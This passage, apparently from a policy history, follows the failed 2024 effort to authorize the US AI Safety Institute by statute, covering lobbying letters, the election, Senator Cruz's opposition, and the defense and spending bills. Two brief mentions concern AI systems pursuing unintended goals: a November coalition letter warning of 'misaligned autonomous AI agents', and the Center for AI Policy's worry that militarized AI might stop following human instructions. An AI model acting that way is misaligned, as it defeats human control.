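The two requests were compatible, but authorizing a voluntary office was easier to achieve. It was a small step that both committees had approved. Overriding state AI laws would have shifted significant power from the states to Washington, and neither committee's bill included it. TechNet did not make preemption a condition of its support, but a leader who read both letters would have learned that part of the industry wanted preemption more than it wanted the institute.

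### Why safety groups backed the same bill

Safety advocates wanted the government to have its own experts who could test the most capable models, because companies have an interest in finding their products safe. They also wanted an institute that would last. The Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024) argued that a statute would let staff take on longer research projects without fearing that a president would end them.

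The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, official sponsors of SB 1047, signed the October letter alongside OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had fought that bill only weeks earlier. They could agree on the institute because the bills to authorize it left open whether testing should remain voluntary. Many companies hoped that a voluntary federal office would weaken the demand for binding rules, while several safety groups hoped it would build the expertise those rules would need.

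When Cantwell and Young introduced S. 4178 in April, the Center for AI Policy had welcomed its plans to test models for biological, cyber and nuclear threats. But the group's *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) criticized the bill for relying "exclusively on voluntary standards." If companies could ignore best practices, the group argued, some would cut corners to release their products first. It nevertheless signed both joint letters, which asked only for voluntary work.

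The sharpest disagreement within the coalition concerned the House bill's ban on using companies' information to regulate them. Companies argued, sensibly, that because participation was voluntary, they would share less if the information might be used against them. The Future of Life Institute replied that the ban was unnecessary because the bill already protected trade secrets and left disclosure voluntary. It warned that the AI Safety Institute might discover a threat to national security and the government would then be unable to act on it. If Congress chose the House text, the group wanted at least this ban removed.

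Under the ban, regulators could still have acted on evidence they obtained elsewhere. But the center might often have been the only office that knew of a problem, and a company could then have challenged any rule by claiming that it was based on protected information.

The Future of Life Institute also feared that AI companies would donate to the Senate bill's proposed foundation to steer the AI Safety Institute's research. The bill directed officials to look for regulations that held back innovation, and the Future of Life Institute thought they should look for gaps in regulation too.

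Safety groups were also more open about the dangers of AI when they wrote on their own. On November 21, the Center for AI Policy and ten other organizations, including SIIA and the Future of Life Institute, sent the four leaders another letter. (The Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024) counts twelve signers, but the letter lists eleven.) The signers warned of AI-powered hacking, terrorism and bioweapons, and of "misaligned autonomous AI agents," meaning systems that act on their own toward goals people did not intend. Neither OpenAI nor any other large AI developer signed.

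### The claim that repealing Biden's order would end the institute

Americans for Responsible Innovation publicly argued that if a new president repealed Biden's executive order, the institute would end too, and that Congress could prevent this by writing the institute into law. The October letter did not include this argument. Trump had already promised to repeal the order, so by this reasoning Congress had a deadline.

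The danger was real, but this account of it was inaccurate, since repealing the order would not by itself close the AI Safety Institute. The Future of Life Institute made a similar mistake in November when it described the AI Safety Institute as "currently authorized by" the order. Trump rescinded the order on returning to office, but this did not undo the institute's creation (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*).

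The mistake may have hurt the bill politically. Scalise's group of House Republicans opposed Biden's order, and advocates were now telling them that the bill would save part of it from Trump. The letter's signers had avoided the subject and could plausibly say they were asking only for a testing office at a nonpartisan agency.

### Lobbying and opposition in the same weeks

The signers had far more money for lobbying than the institute had for testing. Meta alone spent $24.2 million on federal lobbying in 2024, the most of any technology company in Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The AI laboratories spent much less, but their spending was growing fast. OpenAI's rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The same article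 names OpenAI as a backer of the House bill and reports that 648 companies lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before.

These totals do not show how hard anyone worked for the institute. Lobbyists file quarterly disclosures that list the bills they worked on and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency, but they do not have to report which members they met or how much they spent on each bill. Meta and Amazon lobbied on many subjects in 2024, and signing a joint letter takes little effort. The public record is therefore not enough to determine whether the large companies pressed the four leaders in private or only signed the letter.

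Academics complained that year that they could not compete with this spending. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, compared the effort to explaining something to a person "in the front row of a heavy metal concert." Industry and Tegmark's group wanted broadly the same thing for the institute but disagreed about the terms.

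There is no known letter from October 2024 in which a company, trade association or advocacy group opposed authorization. The known opponents were Republican members of Congress, and Cruz had the most power to act on his objection.

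## November 2024: the election and the breakdown of the Senate talks

The four congressional leaders were already discussing an AI package when the joint letter reached them on October 21. Schumer had started the talks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Year-end AI bill gains steam, but Congress has challenges ahead* (2024), and Politico had reported them on October 18. The leaders hoped to attach the package to a must-pass bill in the lame-duck session.

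Outsiders did not know how much the package would cover. Steidler, a think-tank commentator, suspected in *Lame Duck AI Legislation Gets Some Life* that the leaders wanted something bigger than the "rather noncontroversial" measures already out of committee, which he said included a statute for the AI Safety Institute. By election day the expected package was modest. Axios' *AI regulation faces tough path post-election* (2024) reported that Congress would concentrate on research bills, including S. 4178, and leave bias, disinformation, copyright and job losses for the next year. Schumer and Johnson were negotiating a deal that could include some of the research bills. Axios thought Schumer might take his own package to the Senate floor if the talks failed, but he never did.

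### What the election changed

On November 5, Trump won the presidency and Republicans won the Senate with 53 seats. Republicans also kept the House, though that result took another week. From January, they would decide which bills came up in each chamber.

Axios (2024) reported on November 12 that Republicans now had little incentive to make deals with Democrats, because they could wait until they were in charge. Two days later, the law firm Mintz similarly wrote in *AI Under Second Trump Administration* (2024) that Democrats might try to pass AI legislation in the final weeks and that Republicans might hold out for the new Congress. It added that Trump could then try to write his own approach to AI into law with fewer partisan obstacles than Biden had faced.

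Republicans who supported the institute had little to gain by waiting. Both bills already kept the institute's work voluntary, as most of them wanted. In 2025, a Republican Senate would still need sixty votes to overcome an objection on the floor, so at least seven Democrats would have to agree to any bill. Young and Obernolte would also have to start again in committee. Republicans who opposed the institute had much more to gain by waiting, since Democrats would lose the power to schedule votes and committee sessions. In the lame-duck session, a few opponents could delay the bills.

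Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order gave the two parties opposite reasons to care about timing. The Republican platform included the promise, and Trump had repeated it while campaigning, according to *U.S. AI Policy Expectations in the Trump Administration* (2024), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The post also predicted that the new administration would halt the Commerce Department's planned rule on reporting safety tests. That rule did not cover the institute's own testing.

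Democrats now had to assume that a Trump commerce secretary might close the institute. A statute mattered more to them in December than it had in October, and they had reason to compromise on the institute's name or expiry date to get one. Republicans who voted for the bill would now be requiring their own president to keep an office that the Biden administration had created. Trump's appointees could keep the institute without a law, and Republican leaders had little reason to force them to keep it if they did not want it.

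The election also made Senate floor time more valuable to Democrats. Axios counted 24 legislative days left in the year and reported that their main priority was confirming Biden's judicial nominees. They could not do that after January, whereas an AI bill could be reintroduced. With floor time short and Congress possibly putting off full-year budgets with another continuing resolution, the defense bill was the only vehicle left for AI legislation. A House Republican leadership aide told Axios that negotiations over which AI measures to include were continuing. The leading candidates were the bills that the House Science Committee had approved in September, including H.R. 9497, though Axios named only the CREATE AI Act.

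### Cruz in line for the chair

The election changed Cruz's bargaining position the most. As the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, he could already keep the institute out of the defense bill by refusing to agree to it. Before the election, refusing was risky because if Democrats held the Senate, Cantwell could bring the bill back in 2025 and pass it through committee over his objections, as she had in July. After the election, he was due to become chairman in January, and the committee would vote on an AI bill only if he scheduled it. He could therefore turn down any compromise in December and write the next version himself.

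Cantwell had two months left as chair, and in January she would need Cruz's cooperation even to get a hearing. That should have made her more willing to compromise, but Cruz now had less reason to.

The House and Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee already appeared to be having trouble agreeing on another science bill, a renewal of the National Quantum Initiative Act, which funds research on quantum technology. An industry source told Axios that the House had the votes to renew the act but industry had seen no language from Senate Commerce that negotiators could reconcile with the House version. The source did not blame either party for the delay.

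Other senators still acted as though a deal was possible. Mintz's *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams* (2024) reported on November 22 that senators at a post-election hearing had vowed to pass AI bills in the coming weeks, and S. 4178 was one of five bills they discussed. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said in ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations* that he was confident of working with Republicans, especially on national security, but he was speaking about AI legislation in general and gave no date.

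### The optimists and a doubter

The sponsors of the House bill also thought it could still pass. NOTUS interviewed them and several other members between the election and December 5, most likely in late November or early December. At the time, Trump was still considering whether to appoint a White House AI czar, and negotiators had not yet published the defense bill. Trump gave the czar job to the investor David Sacks on December 5.

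Obernolte said he was "highly confident that at least part of it will be able to move," and called a statute for the institute one of his main priorities. Lieu, his Democratic cosponsor, thought there was "a reasonable shot." NOTUS reported that Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats, which is surprising given that Trump had promised to repeal the order behind the institute's work. Republicans may have been better placed to know what their own leaders would accept. But Obernolte could speak only for the House, where his committee's chairman had cosponsored the bill. Its chances of getting into the defense bill also depended on the Senate Commerce Committee, and so on Cruz.

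The optimists' best evidence was that Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who had worked on AI with Schumer since 2023, cosponsored S. 4178 the week before NOTUS published its article. Neither he nor Schumer was among the seven sponsors the Senate listed on November 4, but both were on the list when the Senate printed the bill in December. Schumer had therefore been negotiating over the bill, and had received the October letter, before he formally cosponsored it.

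Rounds supported the bill because he thought a single source of proposed standards would be good for the economy in the long run, and because he did not want every federal department to hire its own AI experts. If the experts were "nested in NIST," he said, all the agencies could draw on them. This second argument presented the institute as a way to limit bureaucracy, which might have answered Scalise's complaint about new agencies. Rounds also sat on the Armed Services Committee, which was negotiating the defense bill. His late decision to join shows that the election did not turn every Senate Republican against the institute. The bill now had four Republican sponsors, but its backers still needed the agreement of the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, who was not a sponsor.

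Bill Foster was doubtful. Besides complaining about money, he told NOTUS that Republicans would never sign on to anything that might cost money or that someone might "portray as regulation," which he called "a big constraint on almost anything." But four Republicans had sponsored S. 4178, and cost was a weak objection to a bill that set no sum for the institute. Foster's point about regulation was stronger. Neither bill regulated anyone, but as he suggested, opponents only needed to be able to describe a bill that way, and Cruz had been doing so since July.

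NOTUS suggested one possible role for the institute under Trump. The new czar might use AI to look for government waste, perhaps with help from the institute and the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk was to lead. This was speculation, and a Republican who believed it would not have needed a statute, since the new administration would keep the institute anyway.

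### Schumer's account of the talks

On December 10, three days after negotiators published a defense bill without the institute, Schumer told the Senate that Republicans had ended the talks (Congressional Record, 2024). He said he and Johnson had agreed that the committees would keep looking for a joint way to pass AI bills by the end of the year. He had been "feeling quite good" about it until the election, after which, he said, "Senate Republicans chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations," abandoning more than a year of good-faith work.

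Schumer described an agreement to keep working and did not claim that he and Johnson had settled on a text or a list of bills. Some press reports made it sound firmer. Two days before the speech, Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) had referred to a "lame-duck deal" that "didn't materialize." *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), is closer to Schumer's account and describes leaders who "debated a deal" through the fall. Schumer also did not mention the institute or S. 4178, so the speech does not show how close the bill came to being included in the package.

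He said that his talks with Johnson had been productive and were continuing, in the hope of finding "opportunities for action in the future." He thanked Young and Rounds as "excellent bipartisan partners," along with their staffs, and said many other Republican senators were as committed as he was. Then he urged the Senate not to let "a handful few on this Senate Republican side," whom he did not name, stop progress on AI.

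Schumer had an interest in blaming Republicans, since he was about to lose his post as majority leader and had little to show for the AI legislation he had promised since 2023. He was also slightly inconsistent, first accusing "Senate Republicans" of walking away and then blaming only a handful. The narrower charge is easier to believe, because a leader looking only for partisan advantage would have had little reason to clear the Republican speaker and praise two Republican senators.

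Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) supported the narrower charge two days later. It reported that a few Senate Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz's objections covered more than the institute. Other AI bills from the Commerce Committee were also stuck, and their sponsors planned to bring them back in 2025. One was John Hickenlooper's VET Act, on outside audits of AI systems, which Republican Shelley Moore Capito co-led. Hickenlooper's spokesperson said the office had made small changes to address colleagues' concerns.

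No Republican leader seems to have given a public account of the talks confirming or disputing Schumer's story. McConnell, who had taken part in October, was giving up the leadership in January, and Republican senators had elected John Thune of South Dakota to succeed him on November 13. The closest thing to a Republican version was Axios's report that Cruz objected to the bills because he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's and the Democrats' approach to regulation. The report does not establish whether he or anyone else left the negotiations, or when. Cruz had opposed the institute since July, so the election cannot have caused his objection, though it did make it easier for him to hold out.

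Young gave Axios a different Republican view, saying he would reintroduce the bill in 2025 and was "happy to call it something else" and to edit it to meet anyone's concerns. He also said that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection to it." But Cruz had offered amendments to delete the institute and to replace the whole bill, and he had explained why in committee. Young may have meant that no one objected to the technical work of testing AI models. If so, he saw the dispute as one about labels, which a new name might end. Cruz's objections seem to have gone further, judging by a letter he had written three weeks earlier.

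### Cruz's letter to the Justice Department

On November 21, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, a British nonprofit that researches AI policy. He asked whether the group had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organization to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. Cruz made the letter public on December 2. Reuters reported it the next day, and Business Day carried the story as *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*.

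The immediate occasion was a conference on safety frameworks for advanced AI, which GovAI was hosting in San Francisco that week with the British AI Safety Institute. It opened the day an international network of AI safety institutes, including the American one, finished its first meeting in the same city. Cruz also listed GovAI's comments to federal agencies, its staff's lobbying in Washington, and its appearance at the Senate's AI Insight Forums, the expert meetings Schumer had organized. He asked the department for any registration records and for its communications with GovAI since the start of 2023, with a deadline of December 12.

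Cruz's evidence for the legal charge was thin. The law covers people who act for a foreign principal, or whose activities a foreign principal directs or largely pays for. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz pointed out that GovAI's leaders lived in Britain, that its American branch had only a "virtual office," and that it collaborated on research with the British institute. These facts show that GovAI is foreign and works with a foreign government body, but Cruz offered no evidence that the British government had directed or paid for the group's lobbying in Washington. He argued that the law's exemption for academic work did not cover an organization that also advocated policies.

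GovAI told reporters that it knew of the request and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. It called itself "a strictly independent organisation." NIST did not immediately comment when FedScoop asked about the letter (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*), and the Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would answer Cruz.

In the letter, Cruz also called the British AI safety institute the United Kingdom's "AI regulator," although it tested models and did research and had no power to regulate companies. He complained that the Biden administration was coordinating with Britain and the European Union "despite having been given no such explicit direction from Congress." His main example was the memorandum the American and British governments had signed in April to align their methods of evaluating AI. He said the administration had not shown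 it to Congress.

Cruz was also suspicious of the American institute's work. GovAI belonged to its consortium, and he thought GovAI had helped shape the institute's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, because the draft cited it several times. He predicted that the guidance would "act as a regulatory framework" for companies. But the guidance was voluntary, GovAI was only one of the consortium's many members, and the citations are weak evidence that GovAI controlled the draft.

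Cruz put the word "safety" in quotation marks and said that its advocates defined it in terms of disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. He wrote that they wanted enforceable standards that would let "unelected bureaucrats" oversee AI developers and censor disfavored material. He accused the administration of imposing "censorship-enabling restrictions," citing NIST guidance that helped developers reduce disinformation and hate speech. He did not discuss the threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity that Biden's order had told NIST to measure. In its press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, his office added that copying Europe would hurt the technology industry in Texas.

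In July, Cruz had presented the institute as a project of large AI companies that wanted friendly regulators. By November he was linking its work to European governments and speech control. The newer complaint undercut the coalition's argument that the United States should keep up with other countries' AI safety institutes, because Cruz saw cooperation with those institutes as a reason for distrust.

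A new name alone would therefore probably not have satisfied Cruz. H.R. 9497 dropped the word "safety," but it still allowed cooperation with "allies and partners," and Cruz objected to how the administration was cooperating with Britain. A statute could have met one of his complaints by giving the explicit direction from Congress that he said was missing, and it could have set limits on international work. He did not propose a statute in the letter, or mention S. 4178 or the authorization campaign. The letter is good evidence of how he regarded the institute two weeks after the election, but it does not show what he told the negotiators.

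## December 2024: the defense bill

On December 7, 2024, the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees published the final text of the defense bill for fiscal 2025. It ran to more than 1,800 pages and did not authorize the AI Safety Institute. The technology policy newsletter *Yippee Ki-Yay, NDAA* (Franklin Square Tech Weekly, 2024) named the institute first among the measures negotiators had left out.

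Congress had been writing the defense bill since May, and supporters of an unrelated measure had four chances to add it. Two of those chances had passed before either institute bill cleared its committee, and a third passed a month before the joint letter of October 21.

### How Congress assembled the bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version, H.R. 8070, 57 to 1 on May 22. The full House passed it 217 to 199 on June 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025). On the floor, members could offer only amendments that the House Rules Committee had cleared for debate.

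The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own version in mid-June, mostly in closed sessions, and approved it 22 to 3. The bill, S. 4638, went onto the Senate calendar on July 8, but the Senate never debated it or voted on an amendment to it.

The committee's leaders made changes by agreement instead. On September 19 the chairman, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and the senior Republican, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, filed a manager's package, a single amendment that combined 93 amendments from other senators. *Senators moving out on defense policy bill* (Bertuca, 2024) reported the filing that afternoon, so the September 20 date in the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), is a day late. The package also included the annual authorizations for the intelligence agencies and the State Department. Reed and Wicker planned to use the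 package and the committee's bill as the Senate's position in talks with the House.

Reed and Wicker negotiated in private with the leaders of the House committee, Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, and Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat. The two chambers did not appoint a conference committee, the formal panel that reconciles House and Senate bills, and had not appointed one for the fiscal 2022 and 2023 bills either. The negotiators drafted the result as an amendment to H.R. 5009, a wildlife bill that the House had passed and the Senate had already amended. This let the Senate skip a separate debate over whether to take up the text.

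The House approved the defense bill on December 11 by 281 to 140. The Senate passed it unchanged on December 18 by 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on December 23.

### Where the institute could have entered

In June, House members could have added the institute to the bill on the floor, and senators could have added it in closed committee sessions. But the Senate Commerce Committee had not yet approved S. 4178, and H.R. 9497 was not introduced until September 9. Scalise also set out his limits on AI bills in June, so House leaders were unlikely to allow a vote on an amendment about the institute.

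The September package was a more realistic chance. By then S. 4178 had been out of committee for seven weeks and H.R. 9497 for eight days. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed and Wicker File Manager's Package*, the committee's leaders, "all relevant committees of jurisdiction" and the Senate leadership had agreed to the amendments. Bertuca called the 93 amendments non-controversial. Cruz had tried to strike the institute from S. 4178 on July 31, so a measure to authorize it could hardly qualify unless he changed his mind.

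E&E News' *Big energy, enviro bills out of Senate NDAA amendment deal* reported that the package also omitted some of the most significant energy and environment bills that lawmakers had hoped to add.

That left the closed negotiations between September and December. The negotiators could still add text that neither chamber had passed, and party leaders sent them requests as late as mid-November. The table lists the twelve members who would normally have had to agree to a provision on the institute, with the positions they had taken by early December.

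| | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Armed Services | Jack Reed: no known position | Roger Wicker: cosponsored S. 4178 |
| House Armed Services | Adam Smith: no known position | Mike Rogers: no known position |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell: sponsored S. 4178 | Ted Cruz: opposed |
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren: cosponsored H.R. 9497 | Frank Lucas: cosponsored H.R. 9497 |
| Senate leaders | Chuck Schumer: cosponsored S. 4178 | Mitch McConnell: no known position |
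| House leaders | Hakeem Jeffries: no known position | Mike Johnson: no known position |

Five of the twelve had sponsored one of the two bills, and only Cruz had publicly opposed the institute. Wicker, one of the four people writing the final text, had cosponsored S. 4178 in July. If the institute had needed only the consent of the armed services committees, it would have had an advocate among those four. Wicker may have cared more about other parts of a very large bill, but his role makes it more likely that the obstacle lay outside those committees.

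### Whether anyone filed the institute bill as an amendment

Senators filed roughly a thousand amendments to S. 4638. Filing one took little effort and had no effect unless the Senate debated the bill or the committee's leaders picked the amendment for their package. The Senate ordered the others "to lie on the table," which left them pending for a debate it never held.

Many of the proposed amendments had little to do with defense. The U.S. Congress' *Congressional Record Volume 170, Number 141* (2024) includes several that senators submitted on September 11, among them one to create new federal judgeships and another on sanctions over a law in the country of Georgia. Cruz and the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly submitted one to exempt some semiconductor projects that the Commerce Department helped pay for from environmental review, so Cruz evidently did not object in principle to putting Commerce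 Department business into the defense bill.

It is unclear whether anyone filed S. 4178 as an amendment to the defense bill. FastDemocracy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), a bill-tracking page, lists five amendments by Cantwell and twelve by Young, but gives only their numbers and sponsors. Any of these, or an amendment from another cosponsor, could have included the institute text. The law firms and newsletters that followed the bill's AI provisions do not seem to have reported such a filing.

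The September package almost certainly did not include the institute. Akin Gump reviewed the AI provisions in the package, the Senate committee's bill and the House bill, and listed nothing from S. 4178 or H.R. 9497. When NOTUS reported during the lame-duck session that the defense bill might include the institute's authorization, the measure was therefore in neither chamber's text, and supporters were asking the negotiators to add something new.

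### What the final bill did on AI

The final bill contained many AI provisions, nearly all of them about the Pentagon. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technology, listed more than two dozen AI sections. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024) described fourteen, ten from the Senate and four from the House.

Two sections set up pilot programs. One gave the secretary of defense a year to start testing uses of AI in biotechnology for national security, with private partners. The other gave the department 60 days to start testing AI software in depots, shipyards and factories, and in managing contracts. Another section required the Pentagon to appoint a "Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer" by April 30, 2025, to work out who belonged to its AI workforce and what they did.

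The bill also directed the Pentagon to build computing infrastructure for military AI, form a working group on AI with allies, and encourage the use of AI in auditing its accounts. Congress asked for yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons and declared that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Lawyers disagreed about what the section on centers of excellence for AI-enabled weapons required. Akin Gump wrote that the Pentagon had to establish one. National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) described a requirement to evaluate whether such centers were feasible, which fits the section's title, "Evaluation of Federated AI-Enabled Weapon Systems Center of Excellence."

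Section 225 came closest to the institute's work. It expanded the duties of the Chief Digital and AI Officer Governing Council, a Pentagon body, to include identifying and assessing AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary got access to them, developing strategies to prevent that access, and recommending laws or other action to Congress and federal agencies. Both bodies dealt with dangerous capabilities, but the council was supposed to keep powerful models away from hostile countries, while the institute worked with companies to find out what their models could do before public release.

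As the law firm Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* noted, the bill did not substantially regulate the use of AI and left out provisions that would have applied generally. It mostly told defense agencies to test AI or plan for its use, so it would have changed little for companies selling AI outside the defense sector.

Negotiators even dropped a civilian safety measure that Senate committees had agreed to include in the September package. It would have given the president 180 days to issue procedures for AI vendors, users and independent researchers to warn the government about AI systems that posed risks to information security, biosecurity or chemical security. ETO's list of AI sections in the final bill includes nothing like it.

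### The AI Security Center and a deleted reference to the institute

The defense bill did establish one AI office by statute. It required the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to set up an AI Security Center within 90 days. An earlier draft of this provision would have named the institute in law without authorizing it.

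That draft was part of the Senate's intelligence authorization bill of June 2024. AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), the copy in ETO's database of AI laws, lists "Coordinating with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" among the center's functions. The center was also to offer outside researchers a subsidized test bed for studying the security of companies' models, with the companies' consent.

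Neither function is in the law. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, requires the center to develop guidance to counter techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information from them, and to promote the secure use of AI by defense contractors and the managers of national security systems. The NSA director may add other functions, so the center could still have worked with the institute, but the section didn't require it to.

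The reference to the institute was already gone by September. Akin Gump's summary of the manager's package lists the same functions for the center as the enacted law and doesn't mention the institute or the test bed. The election therefore cannot explain the deletion. Nobody seems to have said publicly who made it or why. The drafters removed the test bed at the same time, along with an instruction to use resources provided under Biden's executive order, so they may have wanted a smaller center with no ties to the order.

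The center's legal protection resembled what the coalition wanted for the institute. The NSA had announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 without a statute, much as the Commerce Department did with the institute that November. Under the new law, the NSA director could not close the center for three years, and had to send the congressional intelligence committees a report justifying any closure at least six months beforehand. Congress amended the same section in the next year's defense bill, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*.

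Congress was thus willing in December 2024 to write an existing AI office into law, with a 90-day deadline like the one in S. 4178. But this office belonged to an intelligence agency, and its provision came from the intelligence bill. Cruz's committee did not oversee the office, which had no part in the dispute over Biden's AI policy.

### Johnson's national-security test

In mid-November, Speaker Johnson said the defense bill would be "strictly limited to matters pertaining to national security," which might seem to explain why the institute was missing. Jewish Insider's *How the Antisemitism Awareness Act fell apart* reported that he was refusing a request Schumer had made hours earlier to add the Antisemitism Awareness Act, a bill on how the Education Department should judge discrimination at schools and universities. The House had passed that bill 320 to 91 in May, but Schumer had not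 brought it to the Senate floor. Johnson said the Senate should hold its own vote.

On its face, the rule would exclude a testing office at a civilian standards agency, but the institute's supporters could have argued that it qualified. Biden's October national security memorandum had made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary safety testing, and the House bill would have had the center study scenarios that threatened national security. There is no public sign that Johnson applied the rule to the institute or that anyone asked him to.

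He did not hold to it firmly in the original dispute either. Two House Republicans, Mike Lawler and Chip Roy, proposed adding the antisemitism bill after all if Democrats accepted sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Johnson agreed to put the offer to Schumer, according to Jewish Insider. The talks failed because Schumer would not take the sanctions bill as the House had passed it, and Johnson would not take a version that lacked Senate Republican support. By then the two leaders were discussing what each side would get for including the antisemitism bill rather than whether it belonged there.

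The final text departed further from the rule. The U.S. Congress' *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), an updated compilation of the law, lists among its short titles the WILD Act, on wildlife conservation, and an act changing which countries can apply for aid from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a federal foreign-aid agency. Franklin Square Tech Weekly reported that the bill authorized $500 million for Regional Tech Hubs, a Commerce Department program to build up technology industries around the country.

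The tech hubs program is the most relevant to the institute's case because it belonged to the same department and the Senate Commerce Committee had helped create it. If the negotiators followed their usual practice, Cantwell and Cruz both agreed to include it. The bill also funded the replacement of Chinese equipment in American telecommunications networks, which fell within their committee's remit too but had an obvious security purpose. Commerce measures could therefore get into the defense bill when the committee's senior members wanted them there.

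House and Senate negotiators also left out a measure that Johnson's rule would have allowed. The September package had included a requirement, based on a bill by Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, that Americans notify the Treasury when they invested in certain sectors, including AI, in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Restricting such investment was plainly a national-security matter, and Reed and Wicker had listed the Cornyn measure among the amendments with bipartisan agreement.

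The CREATE AI Act was also left out, as the National Law Review noted. It had gone through the same two committees as the institute bills and met open opposition in the Senate committee. The AI measures in the final bill mostly fit Johnson's rule, since almost all of them concerned defense or intelligence agencies. The bill as a whole fits the rule poorly, because it included a conservation act and left out the investment measure.

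Johnson's rule was most useful for rejecting a measure that one side disliked. Republican leaders could have cited it against the institute if Schumer had pressed them, but it did not require them to refuse. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that lawmakers of both parties again had to decide what belonged in a defense bill in December 2025, and they kept out a block on state AI laws that the White House wanted.

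### The Center for AI Policy's reaction

The Center for AI Policy, which had signed both joint letters, praised the defense bill the week after Congress passed it. In *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the group commended Rogers, Smith, Reed and Wicker. It welcomed the governing council's new duties, the AI Security Center and the statement on nuclear weapons. It also welcomed a program of exercises to prepare defense contractors for cyberattacks, and hoped the exercises would cover attacks using AI.

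The group mainly criticized the bill for addressing enemies who might use AI while neglecting the danger of AI that malfunctions. For the fiscal 2026 bill, it asked for testing standards for the AI systems the Pentagon buys, more research on why AI-assisted targeting systems make their recommendations, and help recruiting technical experts. It also wanted the military to consider how giving AI military objectives, including in weapons designed to kill people, might affect the risk that a system stops following human instructions.

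All of these requests concerned the Defense Department. The Center for AI Policy did not mention the AI Safety Institute, though it had warned in November that a new administration could close the office. Its statement was aimed at the armed services committees, which could not have added the institute to the bill without the other committees' consent, so the omission is weak evidence that the group had given up on authorization. When the Senate passed the defense bill, Congress had not yet finished the continuing resolution, to which party leaders had already begun attaching other measures.

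## December 2024: the spending bill and the end of the 118th Congress

The continuing resolution was the last must-pass bill of the 118th Congress. Lawmakers had not finished any full-year budgets for fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*, so leaders of both parties had to agree on another funding extension before December 20.

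### December 17: the first spending bill

The House Appropriations Committee introduced the leaders' deal, the 1,547-page H.R. 10445, on the evening of Tuesday, December 17. According to LegiList's *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2025*, the bill's core provisions would keep most federal programs at their 2024 funding levels until March 14, 2025, and give agencies emergency money for hurricanes, droughts and floods.

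Much of the rest had nothing to do with keeping the government open. Johnson had told Schumer in November that the defense bill was for national security only, but he did not apply that limit to this deal, which included bills on hotel fees, concert tickets and music tourism. Many House Republicans wanted separate votes on the additions. News From The States reported that Johnson defended the package by pointing to disaster victims and struggling farmers, saying "that's what the volume of the pages to this is."

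Two of the additions mattered most to people who followed AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, by Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would make it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and would give platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a victim reports it. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act would restrict American investment in China's technology sector. Ten days earlier, negotiators on the defense bill had dropped a milder measure that only required investors to notify the Treasury. Axios also listed bills on chip supply chains, on Chinese equipment in American telecommunications networks, and on a task force for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

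The deal did not authorize the AI Safety Institute. The bill's table of contents lists seventeen titles in Division D, "Commerce Matters," where measures of this kind were grouped, and none concerns the institute, NIST or the testing of AI models (U.S. Congress, 2024). Axios reported that the bill also left out other AI measures their sponsors had fought for. *Multiple Cruz-Led, Bipartisan Bills Included in End-of-Congress Legislation*, a description of the package by Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee, names eleven bills by committee members but not S. 4178.

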